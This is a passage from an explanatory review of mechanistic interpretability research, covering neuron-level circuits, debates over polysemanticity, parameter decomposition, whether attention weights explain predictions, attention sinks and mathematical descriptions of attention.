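where D(nothing) is the value with all nodes fixed at their averages. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's nodes fixed and the others left alone. Suppose D is 5 for the full model and 1 with all nodes fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the other nodes alone give 1.4, its completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it contributes.

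Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder latents until Arora and colleagues changed how they chose the nodes.

A node's estimated influence is the change in its activation between the two prompts of a pair, multiplied by the slope of D, which is how fast D rises with that activation. Slopes are noisy in deep networks, so researchers usually average them over several intermediate activations. The new method, RelP, instead treats some quantities, including attention weights and normalisation factors, as constants when it calculates the slope. For example, Llama's non-linear function multiplies x by σ(x), so at x = 2 it gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 = 2.18, which is more than the entire output. If σ(x) is treated as a constant, the slope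 is 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, so the contributions add up to the total.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, and the gap between neurons and latents closed. The model has 458,752 neurons in total, and the figure of 200 counts a neuron twice if it matters at two positions.

This does not mean that 200 neurons can replace the whole model. The attention heads keep running during the test, and subtracting D(nothing) removes whatever effect they have on their own. The prompts in a pair also differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the circuit can leave out neurons that make the model predict a verb at all. Neither score measures whether a neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to plural subjects in these sentences could also respond to something unrelated in computer code, as the superposition hypothesis allows.

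*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about Gemma-2-2B, similarly reports that activity in the model is spread over many neurons, but that small sets of them have large effects on particular outputs. The author is less confident that people can understand these neurons, since they often do things like suppress generic tokens.

### From a city to the capital of its state

Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known case study from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the paper's graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features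 with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for separate steps of this task, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these sets changed the model's answer. Both studies therefore indicate that a model works out the state on the way to the capital, even though the prompt doesn't name it. This agreement makes it less likely that the intermediate step is an artefact of the transcoder. But the two studies used different models, so they don't show which units describe a given model better. Neurons are more practical in that they need no additional training and leave no error nodes.

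### The essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes a much broader claim about neurons in his essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in modern models can be understood one at a time, and that the field misread the evidence against this. Some of that evidence came from his own work. He co-wrote the 2020 study *Zoom In* and later launched OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

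*Zoom In* made neuron 4e:55 a famous example of polysemanticity. It is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain this.

Cammarata now thinks the shared feature is a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by different kinds of objects.

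These extra examples support the new interpretation, because a neuron that combined cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. However, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. It therefore matters how much of the response the V explains, which one could test with pictures of cats with no visible V and with plain V shapes that belong to no object.

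Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one use and acquires related uses during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. His example from a language model is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

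Some neurons appear polysemantic only because the observer has not recognized what their inputs have in common. Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that responded mainly to "pr", but also to encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and the Bengali also fitted the pattern once he translated it. He thinks other cases arise because a network learned badly, due to its architecture or training data, and he attributes polysemanticity in early models mostly to such ordinary, fixable problems.

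### What the audits counted

The essay's evidence on language models comes from preliminary audits in which Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine neurons. The figures for GPT-2 XL come from the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

| | OpenAI project, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
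| Criterion | A written label predicts the activations well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that passed | 1.7% of 307,200 | About 70% of a random 500 | Roughly 90% |

In Qwen3-32B, another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a technical companion paper, which had not appeared when the essay came out.

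The rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different models, units and criteria. The blogger thezvi, who considers the essay solid but overstated in some ways, also warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading the rise as a like-for-like improvement.

The comparison within GPT-2 XL is closer, but the criterion still changed. In 2023, a neuron passed if a model could predict its activity well enough from a label GPT-4 wrote. A neuron with a single meaning can fail this test, for example if a short phrase is not enough to predict how strongly it activates, and one with two unrelated meanings can pass if the label lists both. Sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way for a random sample of 500, so it is not a serious problem.

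The unit also matters. A "pole" is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation. In models with gated feed-forward layers, such as Qwen3, a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. If each sign counts separately, a neuron that is positive for legal language and negative for recipes would count as two successes, although many people would say it has two meanings.

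The three categories for Qwen3-32B also add up to about 100%, which leaves no share for neurons with two unrelated functions. Any such neuron would have to be among the few Cammarata doesn't yet understand, unless the labeller found a way to connect its functions.

### How much one label can cover

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, mainly objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

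The history of the "iy" neuron may explain why it also responds to "do it yourself", but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted this. An explanation that connects the uses after the fact is weaker than a label people can use to predict what the neuron will respond to. A monitoring tool needs such labels because it has to work on texts that nobody has examined.

One can argue, however, that a network's concepts needn't match ours. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, an earlier forum post that discusses GPT-2 XL, compares neurons to the English word "gate". The word might seem to have two meanings to people whose culture has separate concepts for pedestrian and vehicle gates, while English speakers see one. As with the discs in the Othello model, though, the claim that every neuron has one meaning becomes very hard to refute if labellers may invent whatever concept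 fits.

Even accurate labels for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. A neuron in a later layer responds to a weighted combination of many earlier ones, and the same neuron may contribute to different results in different combinations. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, and gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that serves a dangerous plan only when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody can check every combination separately. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one part, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword.

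People outside the field were the most enthusiastic about the essay. Thezvi quotes two OpenAI employees who thought it might mark a historic moment, and an observer who joked that interpretability researchers were saying "it's... fine". Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, stressed that the findings had not been verified or peer-reviewed.

Cammarata's claims are more careful than some of the reactions to them. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the essay as a working hypothesis and separates his observations from his explanations and more speculative expectations. He says the idea that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an admiring response, adds that Cammarata could be right about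 the neurons but wrong about what follows from them.

### Telling recursive generalization from superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, a hypothesis about how networks store features. Evidence that neurons are less polysemantic than people thought therefore removes one argument for superposition without refuting it.

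A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. If most of the neurons are clean and stand for different concepts, their directions have to overlap in the residual stream, which is a kind of superposition. Cammarata's argument is therefore a reason to study neurons, but it doesn't make the coordinates of the residual stream any easier to interpret.

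Superposition and recursive generalization differ on which features share a neuron. Under superposition, features that rarely occur together are more likely to share one, whether or not their meanings are related. Recursive generalization predicts that their meanings are related and that the neuron's later uses grew out of earlier ones.

A fair test of whether the texts are related must not depend on the labeller's ingenuity. One could pair two groups of texts that activate the same neuron and, for comparison, pair groups from two different neurons. A labeller would then look for a common concept in each pair without knowing which kind it was. If the labeller found one almost as often when the groups came from different neurons, the 90% figure would mean little.

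The labels should also predict how the neuron responds to new texts, including its weaker responses. *Curve Detectors* (2020), a study of InceptionV1 that Cammarata co-wrote, set a standard of this kind. The study sorted images by how strongly they activated a neuron, classified them at each level of activation, and concluded from the results that any secondary function must be rare.

Researchers could test the account's claims about growth by examining copies of a model saved during training. If "diy" appears after "iy" and before "do it yourself" in many such cases, that would support recursive generalization. If neurons often acquire unrelated uses that rarely occur in the same text, superposition is the better explanation. Both processes could also occur in the same network, and researchers would then need to measure how common each one is.

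### Dividing up the weights

A neuron-level description still treats attention separately, since attention heads have no neurons. It also relies on the architecture's own units being the right ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume instead that neurons, heads and layers often don't correspond to single computations. Their method, parameter decomposition, looks for parts of the weights that the model uses together. Goodfire published the work in May 2026, five months before Cammarata's essay.

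A transcoder's features don't correspond to particular weights in the original model, whereas parameter decomposition splits the original weights into pieces that add up to them again. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents of the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Applied to an input x, a subcomponent gives u(v·x), so it measures x along one direction and writes the result along another. A remainder term makes the sum equal the original matrix exactly.
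2. For each input, an auxiliary function estimates how necessary each subcomponent is.
3. The method weakens or removes the seemingly unnecessary subcomponents in various combinations, and penalises any resulting change in the model's output.
4. Another penalty keeps the number of necessary subcomponents small.

The earlier triangle of three features in two dimensions shows why a matrix may need more subcomponents than it has columns. The matrix Wᵀ, which recovers the three features from two numbers, has two columns but can be split into three subcomponents, each of which reads one of the triangle's directions and writes to one output. When only the first feature is active, the subcomponents contribute 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. Removing the second and third subcomponents, partly or fully, leaves the output at (1, 0, 0), so only the first is necessary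 for this input. The same holds for the other two features, each with its own subcomponent. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would produce only two pieces, and at least two of the three features would use both.

Step 3 has to cover partial combinations because the unnecessary subcomponents could otherwise have large effects that cancel when all of them are removed together. Suppose 100 subcomponents count as unnecessary for some input, and half of them raise a logit by 0.1 each while the other half lower it by 0.1 each. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged. Removing each with a probability of one half typically shifts the logit by about 0.5. But removing only the 50 that raise it lowers the logit by 5, so the model depended on a balance among subcomponents that were counted as unnecessary.

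An earlier version of the method chose the combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that damages the output most, so they call their version adversarial parameter decomposition. The search only approximates checking every combination, but it is a much harder test than removing everything at once.

### Attention computations that span several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieved under standard training, with less feature splitting and about equally interpretable parts. Interpretability is the weakest evidence of the three, because latents from random networks also score well on readable labels. The resistance to adversarial removal is stronger evidence, because it concerns what the weights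 do.

Their most distinctive finding is that subcomponents of the attention matrices had specific roles the researchers could interpret, but typically spanned several heads. This is possible because a layer stores the query matrices of all its heads as one large matrix. If uvᵀ is a subcomponent of that matrix, the vector u has a section for each head, so the subcomponent can use one property of the input to change the queries of several heads at once.

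The effect on the attention scores follows from the same formula as before. Suppose the query subcomponent is uvᵀ and a key subcomponent is u′v′ᵀ, and write u(j) and u′(j) for their sections in head j. For a query from position x and a key from position y, this pair adds

(v·x)(v′·y)(u(j)·u′(j))

to head j's score before scaling. The first two factors depend on the text and are the same in every head. The third is fixed by the weights and determines how strongly each head takes part. If it is 2 in one head and 3 in another, both heads carry out the same operation with different strengths. A researcher who examined either head alone would see only a share of it.

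One query subcomponent in the model responds to some copula verbs, such as "is", and interacts with two key subcomponents. Together with one of these, it detects "it" followed by a copula verb, which helps the model distinguish constructions such as "it is raining" from "there is a problem". Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed attention to the previous token and to the previous syntactic boundary.

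They then traced how subcomponents interact when the model chooses a gendered possessive pronoun or closes a bracket. As a proof of concept, they also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. Such an edit tests an explanation in a way that a label can't, because the researchers have to know which weights to change and what the change should do.

It isn't clear how far these findings extend. Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times larger than the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied. The method also assumes that a network is modular, meaning that it uses different parts of its weights for different inputs. They acknowledge that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that larger networks have such mechanisms.

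Parameter decomposition could also test the claims about neurons. The down-projection is already a sum of pieces of the form uvᵀ, one for each neuron, where v picks out the neuron and u is the vector it adds. If neurons are the real units of feed-forward layers, a method that can choose any pieces should mostly find these. If it consistently finds pieces that combine several neurons, the neuron is the wrong unit, even if its label is readable. The test would need a large model because Cammarata's claim is strongest for modern ones.

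The right unit may differ between parts of a transformer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will work best for every part. He considers feed-forward layers already fairly sparse and tractable, and he expects parameter decomposition to suit attention. For the residual stream, he would use a method that finds multi-dimensional subspaces.

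## What attention weights show and what attention heads do

Attention weights are used in the model's forward pass, but a large weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word is responsible for the model's answer. Introductions to transformers often illustrate attention with a sentence whose words are joined by lines of different thickness. The usual explanation is that the thick lines lead to the words the model treats as relevant. Early studies of BERT seemed to support this reading. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that researchers found heads linking "baked" to its object "cake" and "her" to "lawyer".

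### Different weights with the same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this inference. Their main models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model predicts from that average. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

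They argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. With a measure based on the output's slope, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the BiLSTMs and between 0.48 and 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately before averaging. Each hidden state in a BiLSTM may contain information from the whole text, so a large weight at the position of "waste" may reflect other words too.

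Jain and Wallace also argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should give a different prediction. For one negative review, the model put most of its weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found other weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same probability. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Positive cases of diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in the medical notes settle the diagnosis.

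Different attention weights can easily produce the same output when the output is one number. Suppose the hidden states for three words would contribute 3, 1 and −1 to the score for "positive" if each had all the weight. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a score of 1, even though they put weight on different words. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 words, so there are 179 weights that can be adjusted to keep a single score the same.

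Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights aren't arbitrary, because the model computes them using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations exist.

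"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Setting all attention weights to the same value lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01 on two of the news datasets. The paper dropped these datasets because changing the weights can't test whether attention explains a model's output if the model hardly benefits from those weights.

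They then trained a second BiLSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible. This often worked, which supports Jain and Wallace, although the weights diverged less than when each text had its own alternative. To find out whether the new weights still identified useful words, they gave them to a simple network that sees each word without its context. The F1 scores of this network were:

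| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences from reviews | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On whole reviews, the imitating BiLSTM scored 0.905, about the same as the original, but the simple network did worse with the imitating BiLSTM's weights than with equal weights. This is probably because the imitating BiLSTM had learned to move information about important words into the hidden states of other words. The original weights therefore do identify informative words, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model's attention weights will.

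Both sides accept that attention can give a plausible account, one that makes sense to a person. They disagree mainly about whether a faithful account, one that describes how the model actually reached its answer, must be unique. The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the training method for the imitating model failed to produce different attention weights for two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

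### How far the dispute carries over to transformers

Today's language models compute many sets of attention weights for each token, rather than a single set. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 sets per token. The objection about mixed hidden states applies at least as strongly to these models. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "waste" contains information from earlier words, and a head that reads from this position may be using any of that information.

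The argument about alternative weights carries over to a single head. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that a head's weights can't be recovered from its output when the text is longer than the head's vectors. The output is a weighted sum of value vectors, α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ. Changing the weights by δ₁ to δₙ leaves both the output and the total weight the same if

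δ₁v₁ + … + δₙvₙ = 0 and δ₁ + … + δₙ = 0

For value vectors of length d, these are d + 1 equations in n unknowns, so a text of more than d + 1 tokens always has a nonzero solution. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive if the change is small enough. For instance, with d = 1 and the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a weighted average of 2. The heads of Llama 3.1 8B have d = 128, so this applies to any prompt of 130 tokens or more.

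Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that the result is no longer a set of probabilities and proposes a version that is. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the number of dimensions in the key vectors also matters. All the scores at a position come from one query, so they can't vary independently when the text has more tokens than the key vectors have dimensions. The softmax could therefore never produce many of the alternative weights that would give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter had earlier made much the same objection to weights that no model would produce.

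### Large weights on small vectors

A token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times its transformed vector. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their vectors are (0.01, 0) and (0, 2). The output is

0.9 × (0.01, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0.009, 0.2)

The second token contributes about 22 times as much as the first, although a diagram of the weights would show almost all the attention on the first.

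*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these contributions in BERT. Earlier work had found very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. At this token, larger weights tended to go with shorter transformed vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the contributions were generally small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The length of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. Weights are therefore much more misleading for separators and punctuation than for most words.

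Common words also had shorter vectors, although their weights were not noticeably smaller. In a translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched source words to their translations better than the weights alone did. But length only measures how much a token contributes to one head. Two long contributions can cancel each other, or point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### What a head reads and what it writes

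Weights and vectors come from the QK and OV circuits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied these circuits in small transformers without feed-forward layers. With one attention layer, and leaving out normalisation and position, the logits at position i are

eᵢW_U + Σ αᵢⱼ eⱼW_V W_O W_U

Here eᵢ is the embedding at position i, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and the sum runs over all heads and all positions j up to i. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can encode which tokens tend to follow which. Each of the other terms carries information from the current position or an earlier one to the output.

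If E is the embedding table, a head's complete behaviour in this model is contained in two matrices:

- E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, before scaling.
- E W_V W_O W_U gives the effect of every token on the logit of every other token, if it has all the weight.

A head's two matrices together describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current one and the next. Most heads copied earlier tokens. For example, if "Ralph" occurred earlier and the current token was one that a name might follow, they made "Ralph" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of each head's second matrix to classify 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of tokens that raise each other's logits, though Elhage and colleagues note that this isn't conclusive proof of copying.

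Because the two matrices are separate, a head that promotes correct phrases can also promote incorrect mixtures of them. Suppose a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 whether the current token is "in" or "at", and a weight of 1 on "keep" would raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each. The head then adds 2 to both logits in either case, so it promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" as much as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in trained heads.

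But knowing every entry isn't the same as having a short description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries. The matrices also describe a head completely only in the first layer, where its inputs are embeddings. In the second layer, the input at each position is an embedding e plus the output a of the first layer's heads, and the score expands into four terms:

(eᵢ + aᵢ)W_Q W_Kᵀ(eⱼ + aⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢW_Q W_Kᵀeⱼᵀ + aᵢW_Q W_Kᵀeⱼᵀ + eᵢW_Q W_Kᵀaⱼᵀ + aᵢW_Q W_Kᵀaⱼᵀ

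The last three terms let a second-layer head use the first layer's output. For example, if a first-layer head records the preceding token at each position, a second-layer head can attend to positions that follow a given token. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, work this way.

The QK circuit tends to be easier to read than the OV circuit, because one can plot the attention weights, while the values are vectors with no obvious labels. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) describes a transformer designed to make the values easier to read by passing each number in a value vector through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. In models with 125 million parameters, 44–62% of these numbers became selective detectors for some context, with little loss in performance. This suggests that values are hard to read partly because of how transformers are usually designed. The result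 comes from one training run per design, and the method does not make existing models easier to read.

### Why so much weight goes to the first token

In many language models, a large share of the attention weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) classified at least 70% of the heads in Pythia 410M and several models with about a billion active parameters as first-token heads. The threshold was 30 times the weight the token would get if attention were spread evenly. In a text of 256 tokens, this is only about 12% of the total, so a head can meet the threshold with most of its attention on other tokens.

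Interpreting attention weight as relevance makes little sense for a sink. In a left-to-right model, the first token's hidden state can't contain information about later words. If every text begins with the same start marker, that hidden state is the same for every text, so a head that puts all its weight on the marker adds the same vector each time.

One explanation is that sinks let a head contribute almost nothing. Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. But its output can be close to zero if it puts nearly all its weight on a token whose transformed vector is almost zero. Kobayashi and colleagues reported results for the separator token that fit this explanation, and they cite an earlier finding that changing the weight on that token hardly affected BERT's predictions.

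*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) argues that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention step blends vectors from different positions, and over many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Attention weight on the first token slows this blending. The account predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, since there are more tokens to blend, and Barbero and colleagues found this in small models they trained. When they removed the start marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word had a larger effect on the vectors at other positions.

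A third explanation is that sinks are a by-product of the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues (2024) replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't have this constraint, and sinks didn't appear in models with up to a billion parameters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the softmax but multiplied each head's output by a learned gate, which can bring the output close to zero. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

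These experiments are good evidence that sinks depend on heads having no other way to switch off. They don't refute the other two explanations, because a gate that silences a head also stops it from mixing tokens. Heads could need a sink because of the softmax, and benefit from it by avoiding unwanted output or too much mixing.

Xu's results suggest that the softmax alone isn't enough to produce first-token heads. These heads never appeared in the first two layers of any model he examined, at any stage of training he sampled, although those layers use the same softmax. In the models with about a billion active parameters, first-token heads also formed later than heads that copy repeated sequences. Perhaps the early layers first have to give the first token a distinctive vector that later heads can find, or perhaps being idle is less useful for early heads.

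### One formula and several mathematical descriptions

Mathematicians and machine learning researchers have described attention as an instance of several older methods. Most of these descriptions start from the attention formula, written here for a single query q with keys kⱼ and values vⱼ:

Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The names "query", "key" and "value" come from looking something up in a dictionary. Multiplying all the scores by a larger and larger number brings attention closer to an exact lookup, in which the head returns only the value of the best-matching key. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but with scores of 20 and 10 the first weight is 0.99995. A real head may blend many values, and it returns something even when no key matches well. The dictionary description fits heads that pick out a single token, but it does not predict which heads will do this.

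Tsai and colleagues (2019) described attention as kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates a value at one point by averaging known values and giving nearby points more weight. With exp(q·k/√d) as the measure of nearness, the formula above is exactly the standard estimator. It's also closely related to smoothing with a bell curve, because

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(|q|²/2√d) · exp(|k|²/2√d) · exp(−|q − k|²/2√d)

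The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels in the division. If all keys have the same length, the second cancels too, leaving only a bell curve in the distance between query and key. But trained keys may differ in length. The measure also isn't symmetric, so "cat" may score highly as a key for "the" without the reverse being true. The description has mostly helped people design new forms of attention. Tsai and colleagues used it to build a symmetric variant that performed competitively, but that result doesn't predict what a trained head will do.

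Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, connected attention with a type of memory that recovers a stored pattern from an incomplete version. Their network stores patterns x₁ to xₙ and lowers the energy of its current state ξ, which up to a constant is

½|ξ|² − (1/β) log Σ exp(βxⱼ·ξ)

The slope of this energy is zero when ξ equals the average of the patterns, weighted by the softmax of βxⱼ·ξ. The retrieval rule replaces ξ with that average. With β = 1/√d, one step of the rule is attention in which the keys also serve as the values. A memory normally repeats the step until the state settles, whereas a transformer takes one step, uses a separate matrix to compute its values, and passes the result to a layer with different weights.

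This description led to a testable classification of heads by whether the energy has its minimum near one pattern, near the average of a group, or near the average of all patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in BERT's first layers mostly averaged over many tokens, and that simple averaging could replace them with little loss. Inspecting the weights could have revealed this about BERT without the energy theory. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) relates attention to another memory model, but the approximation needs value vectors of equal length. Real heads don't meet this condition, as the 0.9 and 0.1 example illustrates.

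Attention is also message passing on a graph. The tokens are nodes, and each node adds up messages from its neighbours:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼW_V W_O

The comparison with graph networks is exact for one head if every token is a neighbour of itself and all later tokens. The graph is then the same for every text of the same length, so it contains no information about the sentence, and all the interesting structure is in the attention weights. The comparison has still been useful, because researchers who study graph networks already knew that repeated message passing can make nodes too similar. Over-mixing is the same problem in transformers, and Barbero and colleagues analysed it to reach their prediction about longer texts.

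Geshkovski and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers. In a simple version, each particle lies on a sphere and moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = the part of Σ αᵢⱼxⱼ that runs along the sphere

where αᵢⱼ is the softmax of βxᵢ·xⱼ. They proved that, under broad conditions, the particles gather into clusters and eventually into one point. The following example takes one large step. Two tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 1. The first gives weights of 0.73 to itself and 0.27 to the other, so it moves to (1.73, 0.27), and the second moves to (0.27, 1.73). The angle between them falls from 90° to 72°.

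If the value matrix instead multiplies every vector by −1, the same step sends the tokens to (0.27, −0.27) and (−0.27, 0.27), which are 180° apart. The theory omits feed-forward layers, uses the same simple matrices in every layer, and describes what happens after unlimited time. It predicts that hidden states become more alike with depth. The narrow cone of vectors in GPT-2's last layer fits that prediction, but it may have other causes. A model that merged all its tokens also couldn't predict different words after them.

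These descriptions are compatible because each rewrites the same arithmetic under different simplifications. Researchers can't determine from them what a particular head does, because that depends on the trained matrices. They have to examine individual heads or find a better unit of analysis than the head.

### Is a head a meaningful unit?

Each attention head has its own softmax, which normalizes its weights separately from those of other heads. This makes a head a natural unit of the architecture, but training may not give each head a single function. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study that removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Removing a head may have little effect because the head is useless or because another head performs the same function. In the second case, removing both heads may have a large effect.

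Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, from different random starting points, to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. All six versions learned the task, but with different heads. In one of them, removing four heads lowered the accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. So it makes sense to say that a small set of heads performs the task in one trained model, but a head's position has no significance of its own.

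Some heads also seem to have several roles. In Pythia 1B, Xu found heads that probably act as sinks most of the time but continue a repeated sequence when the text contains one. This would fit the idea that a head puts its attention weight on a sink when its other role doesn't apply. His evidence is weaker for larger models than for the small one, because the models with about a billion active parameters scored only 1–5% on his artificial test before he removed anything.

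Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for smaller units inside a head's scores. They split the matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ into pairs of directions, uₖ for the query side and vₖ for the key side, each with a strength σₖ. The score between residual vectors x and y is then

Σ σₖ(x·uₖ)(y·vₖ)

If the first pair has a strength of 3, x·u₁ = 2 and y·v₁ = 1, it contributes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Since x is the sum of what earlier heads and layers added, one can divide this contribution among them. Franco and colleagues call what one component adds along one direction a signal. They estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then remove the most important signals until the weight falls below a threshold. They use the weight after the softmax because a signal that raised every token's score equally would not change the weights.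 Repeating the procedure for the components that produced the signals traces a circuit for one prompt.

They applied it to completing sentences with the indirect object, such as "Anna" in the earlier example. The circuits formed clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small, and more on small differences in wording in Pythia-160M. Averaging over prompts could therefore produce a circuit that the model doesn't use in full for any single prompt.

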